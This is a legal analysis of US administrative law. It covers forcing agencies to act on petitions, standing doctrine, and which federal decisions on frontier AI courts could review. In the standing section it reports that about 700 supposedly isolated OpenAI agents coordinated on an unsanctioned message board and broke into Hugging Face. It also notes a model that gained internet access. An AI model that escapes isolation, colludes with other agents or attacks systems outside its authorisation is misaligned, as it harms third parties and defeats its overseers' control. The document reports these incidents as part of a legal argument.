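In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to make the FCC decide a petition to repeal a 1949 policy that lets the agency act against broadcasters that deliberately distort the news. A bipartisan group of former FCC officials had filed the petition on 13 November 2025, arguing that the policy invites partisan abuse. According to TV Technology's *Critics Sue to Force an FCC Ruling on ‘News Distortion’ Policy*, the FCC's chairman replied publicly, "How about no". That reply was not a decision that the officials could challenge.

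The former officials and an association of broadcast journalists went to court on 28 April 2026. Protect Democracy's *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2026) asked the court to order the FCC to act within 90 days. The court ordered the FCC to respond to the lawsuit. On 22 June, the day it did so, the acting head of its Media Bureau dismissed the original petition to the agency in a two-page letter.

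The officials had called their document a "Petition for Special Relief", which FCC rules provide for in certain cable television matters, and the bureau found no rule that allowed it here. Its letter did not discuss whether the policy should stay. The FCC's *Opposition of Federal Communications Commission to Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2026) argued that the officials could now ask the full Commission to review the letter, and could sue if the Commission upheld it.

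Protect Democracy's *Petitioners Reply Brief* (2026) called the dismissal an "irregular, eleventh-hour administrative ploy". FCC Commissioner Gomez also objected, in *Statement of Commissioner Gomez on Media Bureau Summary Dismissal of Petition* (2026), that using a staff letter shielded the matter from judicial review, because only final decisions of the full Commission can go to court. She offered to vote on an order that the petitioners could appeal.

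On 9 September the judges declined to issue mandamus. Radio Ink's *DC Circuit Won’t Force FCC Action on News Distortion Policy* quotes their reason, that the petitioners had "failed to establish that they have no other adequate means to seek relief". That reason does not depend on whether the FCC had taken too long.

The ruling is defensible, since mandamus is a last resort and the petitioners could still appeal within the agency. But as the July ruling on the television merger shows, no statute sets a deadline for the full Commission to review a staff decision, and the court cannot hear a challenge to that decision until the Commission has reviewed it. An agency that has been silent on a petition can therefore respond with a staff letter and then leave the appeal unanswered.

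The D.C. Circuit is considering a similar dispute over an FCC staff order that rejected a challenge to a Philadelphia Fox station's licence. In October the court told the FCC to respond to an advocacy group that wants the full Commission to review the order, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*. In November the FCC asked the court to reject the group's request.

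The former officials might have avoided some of this trouble by filing an ordinary rulemaking petition under the FCC's procedures. The same court had accepted meetings and letters as a petition in the case about sored horses, but a petitioner would be unwise to rely on that when an agency has detailed filing rules and wants a reason to refuse.

### Petitions about fast-moving technology

AI developers release new models much faster than courts act on agency delay. The chlorpyrifos petitioners waited seven years and eleven months for their first order. A petitioner who had waited that long by December 2026 would have filed in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model.

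A petition about one named model could therefore be out of date long before a court considered the delay. A request for a general rule, such as a duty to report certain dangerous capabilities, would stay relevant longer. The petitioner could also argue under the third and fifth *TRAC* factors that each month of delay exposes the public to more capable systems. The agency might reply that the technology is changing too quickly to write a sensible rule yet, but it could give that reason in a written denial, which a court could review.

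## Who may sue over a regulator's failure to act?

Any interested person can file a rulemaking petition, but far fewer people can go to court when the agency denies or ignores it. At least one plaintiff has to show standing before a federal court will consider the agency's reasons or its delay. In *Gettman v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2002), the agency had denied a man's petition to reclassify marijuana. The D.C. Circuit turned away his challenge, holding that the right to petition did not by itself give him standing and that he also needed a concrete injury.

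The standing requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". Justice Scalia summed it up as "What's it to you?", which Justice Kavanaugh quoted in the Supreme Court's opinion in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024).

### Injury, causation and redressability

To have standing, a plaintiff must show injury, causation and redressability. Redressability means that a court order would probably relieve the injury. The injury must affect the plaintiff personally and must have already happened or be likely to happen soon.

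A company that an agency has fined can easily meet all three requirements, but someone who complains that the agency left a company alone may struggle with each. Suppose the agency denies the tenants' petition for cut-off switches on portable heaters. Most of the tenants have never had a fire and may never have one. If a heater does start a fire, the agency will only have failed to intervene, whereas the manufacturer built the heater and a careless visitor may have knocked it over. A court could send the petition back to the agency, but the agency might deny it again. The best plaintiff would be a tenant who has already had a fire and still has to use the same heaters.

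*Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* shows how strictly courts can apply these requirements. The FDA relaxed its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone in 2016 and 2021, allowing nurse practitioners to prescribe it and later dropping the requirement for an in-person visit. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion sued, although they neither prescribed nor used the drug. They argued that more women would suffer complications, and that treating these women would violate doctors' consciences, take time from other patients and raise insurance costs.

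A unanimous Court held that the doctors lacked standing. Federal law already let them refuse to take part in abortions, and they had no evidence that the changes had sent them more patients. Kavanaugh added that even a predictable effect can be too remote. For example, if an agency raised a speed limit from 65 to 80 miles per hour, an emergency room doctor could not sue over having more crash victims to treat.

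He did list people who can often sue over the "under-regulation" of a business, including its competitors, customers and suppliers. They must still show that the business will react predictably to the government's decision and that its reaction will probably injure them.

An advocacy group can sue for its members if at least one of them would have standing, the case fits the group's purpose, and the members need not take part individually. Suing on its own behalf is harder. The associations in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) did not gain standing from their objections to the FDA's decisions or from the money they had spent, according to the headnotes in a published copy of the Supreme Court's opinion. If spending were enough, any group could gain standing by paying for a study of a policy it disliked.

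In the Supreme Court's *Massachusetts v. EPA* ruling, Justice Stevens explained that when Congress has given people a procedural right to protect a concrete interest, they need only show "some possibility" that a court order would make the agency reconsider. They need not prove that the agency would then change its decision. Without this rule, hardly anyone could challenge a denied petition, because courts almost never order an agency to grant one. The rule relaxes the redressability and immediacy requirements, but the plaintiff must still have an injury. The procedural right in *Massachusetts* came from the Clean Air Act, so an agency could argue that the APA's general right to petition deserves less weight.

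### Suing over a risk

Regulators often try to prevent harm that has not happened yet, so plaintiffs may be able to point only to a risk of harm. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) is one of the most favourable precedents for them. The NRDC challenged a rule that allowed 16.8 million pounds of new production and consumption of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Its expert expected more than 2,000 extra cases of nonfatal skin cancer and more than 10 deaths.

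The judges first dismissed the case because they considered each member's annual risk trivial. They reversed themselves after EPA's expert told them that lifetime risk was a better measure. An industry expert put one person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and EPA's expert put it at 1 in 129,000. The NRDC had about 490,000 members, so the expected number of cases among them was:

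- 490,000 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 2.5, on the industry's figure
- 490,000 ÷ 129,000 ≈ 3.8, on EPA's figure

The court inferred that two to four members would develop cancer and held that this was enough for standing. If the members' risks are independent, the chance that at least one develops cancer is about 91% using the industry's figure and 98% using EPA's.

The precedent is limited because the judges expressly declined to decide whether courts should assess standing numerically, and because EPA had permitted the production itself. That permission made causation easier to show than it is when an agency refuses to make a rule.

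The D.C. Circuit took a stricter approach a year later in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). After the recall of 14.4 million Firestone tyres, Congress had told the government to require new cars to have systems that warn drivers of underinflated tyres. Public Citizen, which had 130,000 members, argued that the resulting rule was too weak, partly because the warning light could take 20 minutes to come on. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that a plaintiff must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial overall probability of harm. The court asked Public Citizen for more evidence and dismissed its case in 2008.

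In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a large group must identify a member who will suffer harm and cannot rely on the statistical likelihood that some unnamed member will. A named NRDC member would have had a personal risk of about 1 in 200,000, which looks much less impressive than two to four cases across the whole membership. The legal scholar Bradford Mank wrote in 2010 that *Summers* rejected standing based on probability. In a 2011 article, he noted that his view of what *Summers* meant for the NRDC decision had "changed somewhat".

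The Supreme Court used even stricter language in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), in which lawyers and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls to people abroad. It held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance that might never happen. Taken literally, that standard would rule out almost every case about safety, but the Court acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk", and it has repeated that alternative since. In *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, Kavanaugh cited *Clapper* for the milder requirement that an injury be "likely to occur soon".

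### Do states have an easier time?

In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Court focused on Massachusetts's standing because a case can go ahead if just one petitioner has standing. Stevens held that the state deserved "special solicitude", meaning more favourable treatment than a private plaintiff. States gave up powers they could have used to protect themselves when they joined the Union. Massachusetts, for example, cannot negotiate an emissions treaty with China, and federal law may stop it from limiting emissions from cars. Congress had told EPA to protect the state in these matters and had given the state a right to challenge the denial of a petition.

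Stevens then applied the ordinary three-part test. Massachusetts owned much of its coastline, including about 53 coastal parks, beaches, reservations and wildlife sites. Its experts said that the sea had risen 10 to 20 centimetres in the twentieth century and was already taking land, and that repairs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, so EPA's refusal to regulate contributed to the loss, and regulation would reduce the risk "to some extent".

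Chief Justice Roberts's dissent, which FindLaw reproduces, disputed each step of the majority's reasoning, which he summarised as "Every little bit helps, so Massachusetts can sue over any little bit." He found no basis for special solicitude in earlier cases or in the Clean Air Act, which gave states and private plaintiffs the same right to sue. He added that the majority had also relied on the state's loss as a landowner, an injury any beachfront owner could suffer. The state's experts predicted a rise of 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100, but he noted that their model of the coast had an average error of about 30 centimetres. He also pointed out that new American vehicles produced only a fraction of 4% of global greenhouse gas emissions, and that about 80% of emissions came from other countries.

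Roberts was right that the majority blurred the state's roles as sovereign and landowner. His objection that the regulated source contributed too little to the harm is less convincing, because if a plaintiff had to show that a rule would prevent most of the harm, nobody could challenge a refusal to regulate any single source of a large problem.

The majority left it unclear how much special solicitude helps a state, and Mank concluded that it had provided no clear test for state standing. In their paper *Massachusetts v. EPA*, Watts and Wildermuth (2007) suggested that the test should depend on the kind of interest a state is protecting. (Wildermuth had represented five states that supported the challengers.) In their view, a state that owns damaged property should have to meet the same test as any other owner, and a state suing to protect its residents' health should have to show an injury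 to itself or to them. But if a federal agency overrides a state's laws, they argued, the state should not have to meet the usual test, because the agency has interfered with its power to govern.

In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court made it harder for states to sue over weak enforcement. Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest first, arguing that fewer arrests would raise their spending on prisons and public services. Justice Kavanaugh accepted that these costs were an injury, but he held that courts do not traditionally grant relief to a party who wants the government to arrest or prosecute someone else. He added that federal policies often affect state budgets indirectly, and that a claim based only on such effects is weaker.

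Kavanaugh distinguished *Massachusetts v. EPA* because it concerned the denial of a petition authorised by statute, not a decision about enforcement. States can therefore still rely on the 2007 decision when an agency refuses to make a rule. The future of special solicitude is less certain. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Barrett, advised lower courts not to use the idea. Roberts and Alito had rejected it in 2007, so five current justices have written or joined opinions against it.

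### The August 2026 ruling on postal ballots

On 24 August 2026 the same Court blocked a suit by 23 states and the District of Columbia without mentioning special solicitude. In a March order, President Trump had told the Department of Homeland Security to send each state a list of its adult citizens. He also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting officials who issue ballots to ineligible voters, and the Postal Service to propose rules on postal ballots. A trial judge barred the government from applying these provisions to the suing states until after the November elections.

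In *Trump v. California* (2026), a majority of the Supreme Court lifted that bar while the government appealed. It held that the states probably lacked standing because the order was an internal instruction that did not require them to do anything, including use the lists. The majority wrote that the instruction to prosecutors "does nothing to them", since it only set priorities for enforcing existing laws. The states also argued that the order infringed their authority over elections, but the majority answered that the order did not regulate how they registered voters.

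The states had already begun planning and retraining staff, but the majority, following *Clapper*, held that money spent on a "speculative threat" does not count as an injury. When the states sued, nobody could be sure whether the Postal Service would propose a rule, how it would respond to comments, or what a final rule would contain. If a final rule harmed the states, they could challenge it then.

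Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kagan, thought the states faced a credible threat of prosecution. The government had told the Court that a state's refusal to consider a list could be evidence of intent to break the law. Justice Jackson pointed out that some states had already bought envelopes that the proposed rule would make unusable, and that election officials cannot wait until the last moment to prepare. She accused the majority of inventing a requirement that government action be final before it can injure a plaintiff.

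The dissenters were more persuasive about the envelopes, because the order specified a change to them and set a timetable. CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026) reports that the Postal Service moved to finalise its rule three days before the Court called such a rule hypothetical. The majority avoided this problem by judging standing as of the day the states sued. The ruling is also provisional, because JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026) reports that the Court found only that the government was likely to succeed.

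The decision hurts petitioners less than people who sue over an early directive, because the denial of a petition is normally final. If a president only told agencies to avoid regulating AI, states would probably have to wait, but they could sue once an agency denied a petition. An agency might still adapt the majority's reasoning about speculative injuries and argue that a remand would not relieve the petitioner's injury, since nobody can know whether the agency would then propose a rule or what the final rule would contain. *Massachusetts v. EPA* answers that argument by requiring only some possibility that the agency will reconsider. Petitioners would have serious difficulty establishing standing if the Court abandoned that standard.

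### Four possible plaintiffs over frontier AI

If a federal agency denies a petition for a frontier AI safety rule that it has the power to issue, four kinds of plaintiff might challenge the denial.

| Plaintiff | Injury | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A firm or state whose computers an AI agent has breached | Intrusion, repair costs and the risk of another attack | Showing that a rule would make another attack less likely |
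| A state that spends money preparing for or responding to AI incidents | Costs to its budget | The costs may be indirect or voluntary |
| A membership group that fears a catastrophe | Its members' increased risk of death | Putting a credible number on the risk |
| A citizen who fears extinction | The same risk to one person | Showing that the danger is likely and close enough |

The firm or state that has suffered a breach has the strongest claim. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An intrusion into a company's computers is a concrete injury that affects the company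 personally, so a court would readily find that part of the test met.

However, a plaintiff who wants a court order about future conduct must show a real risk of future injury, not just a past injury. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked could not get an order against chokeholds because he could not show that they would probably choke him again. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for its losses, but to challenge a regulator it would have to show a real risk of another intrusion.

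It would have some evidence. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused work on its most capable models in September after a research model gained limited internet access, two months after the break-in. The agency would reply that OpenAI has since tightened its controls and now trains frontier models without live internet access. That reply is weaker if other developers' agents could also reach Hugging Face, or if OpenAI could relax its controls at will.

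It is uncertain whether a rule would have prevented the July attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, so a rule that only required isolation would have covered what the company thought it was already doing. A rule requiring outsiders to test the isolation before an evaluation began might well have exposed the weakness. Hugging Face would not have to prove that such a rule would stop every attack, because in 2007 the majority accepted a partial reduction in risk. It would still need an expert to explain how the agents escaped and which measure would probably have stopped them. Hugging Face would have a much better case if its petition asked for that measure than if it asked the agency to make AI safe.

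Courts assessing causation look for predictable reactions by third parties. Here they should ask whether developers would predictably obey the rule and whether obeying it would make attacks less likely. An agency could argue instead that, because the agents behaved in a way their developer had not authorised, nobody can predict what such systems will do or trace an attack to the absence of a rule. Accepting that argument would reward regulators for ignoring the least predictable technology.

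If an agent had breached a state's own benefits or hospital system, the state would be in much the same position as Hugging Face. Its claim would resemble Massachusetts's claim as a landowner, and it would not need special solicitude. A state that had spent money only on preparing for attacks would have more trouble showing standing. The agency could cite *Clapper* and the postal ballot ruling if no attack was imminent, and *United States v. Texas* if the state complained of extra work for its police or emergency services. The state's best answer would be that it was responding to attacks that had already happened. A state could also sue if a federal agency blocked its AI law, but that suit would challenge the agency's action rather than its inaction.

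A membership group would probably start with the NRDC calculation, but having more members doesn't raise the chance that one of them will die in a disaster that kills everyone. Suppose the lack of a rule adds 1 in 200,000 to each person's lifetime risk of dying in such an AI disaster. A group of 490,000 members could again expect about 2.5 deaths. But skin cancers strike people separately, whereas this disaster would kill every member or none, so the chance that even one member dies because of the missing rule stays at 1 in 200,000. The group would do better to argue that each member's own risk is high enough for standing.

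If a credible expert put the added risk at 1 in 100, that would be far greater than the risk in the NRDC case, but evidence for such a number would be hard to find. In the NRDC case, both sides relied on a model built by EPA's expert. No comparable model of AI catastrophe exists, so experts can offer only judgements, and an agency would find others who disagreed.

The group could still cite a footnote in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where the Supreme Court quoted an appeals court's statement that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff needs to show. The majority also described the risk of climate catastrophe as "remote" but "nevertheless real". These passages are the best support for standing based on a small chance of disaster, but they came in a case where the state was already losing land. *Public Citizen* and *Clapper* weigh against standing on that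 basis, and the present Court would probably follow them.

The group might also quote AI companies. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* notes that their executives increasingly say the technology could threaten humanity's existence, and asks whether anyone can sue before that happens. According to its headline, lawyers say "Not So Fast". In 2007 Stevens gave considerable weight to EPA's agreement that climate change needed attention, so a similar statement by an AI regulator would help the group more than one by an executive. A general warning would still not show how much a particular rule would reduce the danger.

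A single citizen who fears extinction has the weakest case of the four. Kavanaugh made clear in the mifepristone case that fear and disagreement with what other people are doing are not injuries that give standing, so the citizen would have to rely on the danger itself. The fact that everyone else faces the same danger would not defeat standing, because the Court has accepted concrete injuries that many people share, and death is concrete. The case would more likely fail because the citizen could not show that extinction was likely or close enough, or that the missing rule made a real difference.

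This outcome is hard to defend on grounds of safety. Unlike a breach, which a company can survive and sue over, an extinction would leave nobody to sue, so a court that waits for a more definite injury may wait too long. In 2007 Stevens quoted an earlier warning that "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody" if courts denied standing for widely shared injuries. But Kavanaugh argued that standing requirements leave many decisions to elected officials, who can weigh a wider range of interests than a judge who hears from two parties. If a small and disputed chance of disaster were enough for standing, anyone could also sue the government over pandemics, asteroids or nuclear weapons, and judges would have to decide which experts to believe.

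The citizen and the membership group should look for a co-plaintiff that an AI agent has already harmed and could harm again, because only one plaintiff needs standing for the court to review the agency's refusal.

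## Which federal decisions about frontier AI could a court review today?

As of December 2026, no federal statute puts an agency in charge of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The White House oversees these models mainly through voluntary arrangements with developers, so an outsider has very little to challenge. A petitioner would have to rely on an older law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) administer the most useful ones, though neither agency's laws fit frontier AI well. Officials have used export controls to force a frontier model off the market, but Congress exempted those controls from the APA.

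### The June order and the voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up two things.

President Trump's AI cybersecurity order calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body. The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that is dangerous for another reason, such as its knowledge of pathogens, might fall below the threshold.

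The other was a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

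Under section 3(c), this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for new models. A developer can decline to take part without breaking the law, and the order does not give the NSA power to stop a release, even if the test results are alarming.

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The White House would not publish it, although it was apparently unclassified. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House that week.

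Suppose the NSA decides that a new model falls below the threshold, and a citizens' group disagrees. No statute tells the director how to make that judgment, so a court would probably find it committed to agency discretion. The decision also may not be final agency action. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a final action must settle someone's rights or obligations or have legal consequences. The NSA's decision may do neither, because a developer may lawfully release its model whatever the NSA concludes.

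A company that officials leave off the list of trusted partners would have a more concrete complaint, because its competitors would get a powerful model first. It would still need to identify a legal standard that the officials violated and show that they, rather than the developer, kept it off the list.

The order doesn't supply that standard. Trump used the word "shall" throughout and set several deadlines, but under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials had missed the August deadline, an outsider could not have sued to enforce it the way petitioners do when an agency misses a statutory deadline.

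### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The companies that signed the accord agreed to four voluntary steps, including robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to study the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories left open the possibility of Congress or regulators making the steps compulsory later.

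On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force to oversee the accord. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, head it. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority.

A petition to the Super Intelligence Force would probably achieve nothing. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that President Reagan's task force on deregulation, which was led by his vice president and included cabinet members, was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act because it had no substantial authority independent of the President. The Force looks similar. Its leaders' own departments are still agencies, so a petitioner would do better to petition the FTC, whose chairman helps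 lead the Force.

Oversight may become even more private. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a plan under which Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Stockbrokers have such an organisation, but Congress put it under the SEC, which must approve most of its rules, and people can challenge the SEC's decisions in court. Without a similar statute, an AI organisation would be a private body for APA purposes, and nobody could petition it under section 553(e).

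### Why a petitioner needs a statute

Neither a petition nor an executive order can expand an agency's powers. The President can only tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them. If someone petitioned the NSA to license frontier models and cited only the June order, the NSA could correctly reply that it had no authority to license them. A court would review that question de novo, meaning without deference to the agency, and would almost certainly agree with the NSA.

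Section 3(c) of the order prevents officials from treating the framework as a licensing scheme, but section 5(a) preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Five federal decisions are worth examining as candidates for court review.

| Body or law | Binding rules on frontier risk? | Mandatory duty? | Could a court review a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | None to regulate | Very unlikely |
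| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, where a practice is deceptive or unfairly harms consumers | To answer a petition | Yes, if the request is for a rule |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Only if the AI system is a "consumer product" | To answer a petition and give reasons | Yes, including a claim that it lacks authority |
| Export controls | Yes, on exports and releases to foreign nationals | To control technologies that officials identify | Not under the APA |
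| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, on reporting | None | Unlikely |

### The standards centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most relevant expertise but the least power. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and technical standards agency, and it tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports.

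The AI work Congress has given NIST consists of research and voluntary standards. A 2021 law required NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks. NIST published it in January 2023, and companies do not have to follow it.

Because the APA's definition of a rule includes guidance, someone could petition NIST for a guideline on, for example, how to test whether AI agents can escape from an isolated computer. NIST should answer, but if it denied the petition, a judge would have trouble finding a statutory standard for reviewing the denial. The petitioner would also have trouble showing that a voluntary guideline would relieve an injury.

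### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC, which protects consumers and competition, can make binding rules that define the "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" its statute forbids in commerce. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

A petition could ask the FTC to declare it unfair to sell consumers an AI agent without first testing whether the agent will leak their passwords. That is close to the FTC's ordinary work on data security. A petition about catastrophic risk would be harder. The FTC could reply that Congress was concerned with people's dealings as consumers, not with disasters that would strike everyone, and it could cite the major questions doctrine. The FTC must also have reason to believe that a practice is "prevalent" before it proposes a rule of this kind, which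 is hard to show when only a handful of companies build frontier models and the harm has not happened yet.

Under the statute, the FTC "may" make these rules, so a court could not order it to make one. A court could review the denial of a petition under *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but the petitioner would be in a weaker position than the states were in 2007, because the FTC has no equivalent of EPA's duty to regulate once it finds a danger. If the FTC wanted to see how the September accord worked before writing a rule, a court would probably accept that for a while.

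The FTC can also prosecute individual companies for deception. If a developer falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could sue it, even though the accord itself is only morally binding. But if the FTC chose not to enforce the law against that developer, *Heckler v. Chaney* would bar courts from reviewing the decision.

### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

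The CPSC sets safety standards for goods that people use at home, at school or for recreation. Someone who wanted portable heaters to have a cut-off switch would ask this agency to require one. Its statute covers an "article" made for consumers. A talking toy with a language model inside clearly qualifies, but a court could decide that a model people reach over the internet is a service, not an article.

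The statute also covers risks of death, injury and illness, so a rule could address a chatbot that gave lethal medical advice but probably not an agent that stole a company's data. If the CPSC denied a petition because it thought it had no power over software, a court would review that legal conclusion de novo.

The CPSC's petition rules are unusually favorable to petitioners who can get past those obstacles. Under 15 U.S.C. § 2058(i), the agency has to grant or deny a rulemaking petition within a reasonable time and state its reasons. It may deny a petition on the ground that a voluntary standard exists only if it has found that the standard will probably eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and that companies will substantially comply. To deny a petition because of the September accord, the CPSC would therefore have to examine what the companies had promised and whether they were doing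 it, and a court could check that it had.

None of the other four candidates has a comparable rule. Unfortunately, this one belongs to an agency whose powers are poorly suited to frontier AI.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department has shown that it can shut down a frontier model within hours. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed licensing, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Anthropic a letter about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter required a licence to export the models or give any foreign person access to them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

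BIS used an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without notice and comment. BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but never to control access to an AI model. The government was concerned about a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse, though Anthropic considered the bypass minor. The department told Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

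It is unclear whether the letter was lawful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, yet restricted every foreign national. It also casts doubt on whether BIS can treat a chat with a model as an export. A user who types a question never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The best counterargument is that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers.

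The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive. The company argued, among other things, that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the suit did not settle these questions.

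Someone who wanted the government to do more would face a bigger obstacle, because 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts the department's functions under the Export Control Reform Act from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of the APA. The department therefore need not seek comments on its controls, and a petitioner has no APA right to request a control, to receive an answer or reasons, or to have a court review a refusal.

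Without the exemption, a court might have been able to enforce a duty in the Act. The Act directs the President to run a continuing process to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and says the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls" on them. A petitioner could try mandamus, which does not depend on the APA. But mandamus requires a clear duty that leaves the official no choice, and officials have considerable discretion over which technologies to identify and which controls are "appropriate".

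Plaintiffs can still argue that the department has exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company argued that the department had exceeded its powers by putting it on a trade blacklist over allegations of forced labour. Because the APA did not apply, the company had to show an extreme and obvious legal error, and the D.C. Circuit thought it was unlikely to succeed. Anthropic or Legion could have made a similar argument about the June letter. That argument would be of little use to a citizen who thinks the department should have kept the controls, because an agency does not usually exceed its powers by lifting a restriction.

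### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct industry for national defence, for example by requiring companies to fill government orders first. It also lets the government collect information about industrial capacity. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Act to require developers to report on their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

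In principle, an agency could issue a new reporting rule under the same Act. But a petitioner could not force the agency to answer a request for one, because the Act exempts its regulations from sections 551 to 559 of the APA, which include the right to petition. The Act does require public comment on most proposed regulations.

Unlike the export control statute, this Act does not exclude judicial review under the APA. But because it permits rather than requires the President to act, a court would probably find no standard for judging a refusal. Most of its powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so a petitioner would need to check that they were still in force.

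### The President and the military

Many of these powers formally belong to the President, which further complicates court review. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts had lost a House seat because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees living abroad. The Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the APA. Congress had not expressly included the President, and out of respect for the separation of powers, the Court would not assume that it meant to.

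The Court also refused to review the Secretary of Commerce's census report under the APA. The report was not final, because the President sends the official numbers to Congress and could have told the Secretary to change them. By the same logic, if officials only advise the President on whether to restrict a model, a court could not review their advice or the President's decision under the APA.

People can challenge a president's actions on constitutional grounds, and they often challenge an executive order by suing the official who carries it out. That approach works badly for inaction, because when a president decides to do nothing, there may be no official carrying out an order. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a dispute over the closure of a naval shipyard, the Supreme Court held that judges cannot review how a president uses discretion granted by a statute.

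The section 553 exception for military and foreign affairs functions also removes the right to petition over some decisions. The NSA is part of the military, so its testing of whether a model could attack computer networks is very likely a military function. But the exception depends on the function, not on how important the subject is to national security. The FTC could not use it to reject a petition about consumers' passwords merely because the armed forces also use AI.

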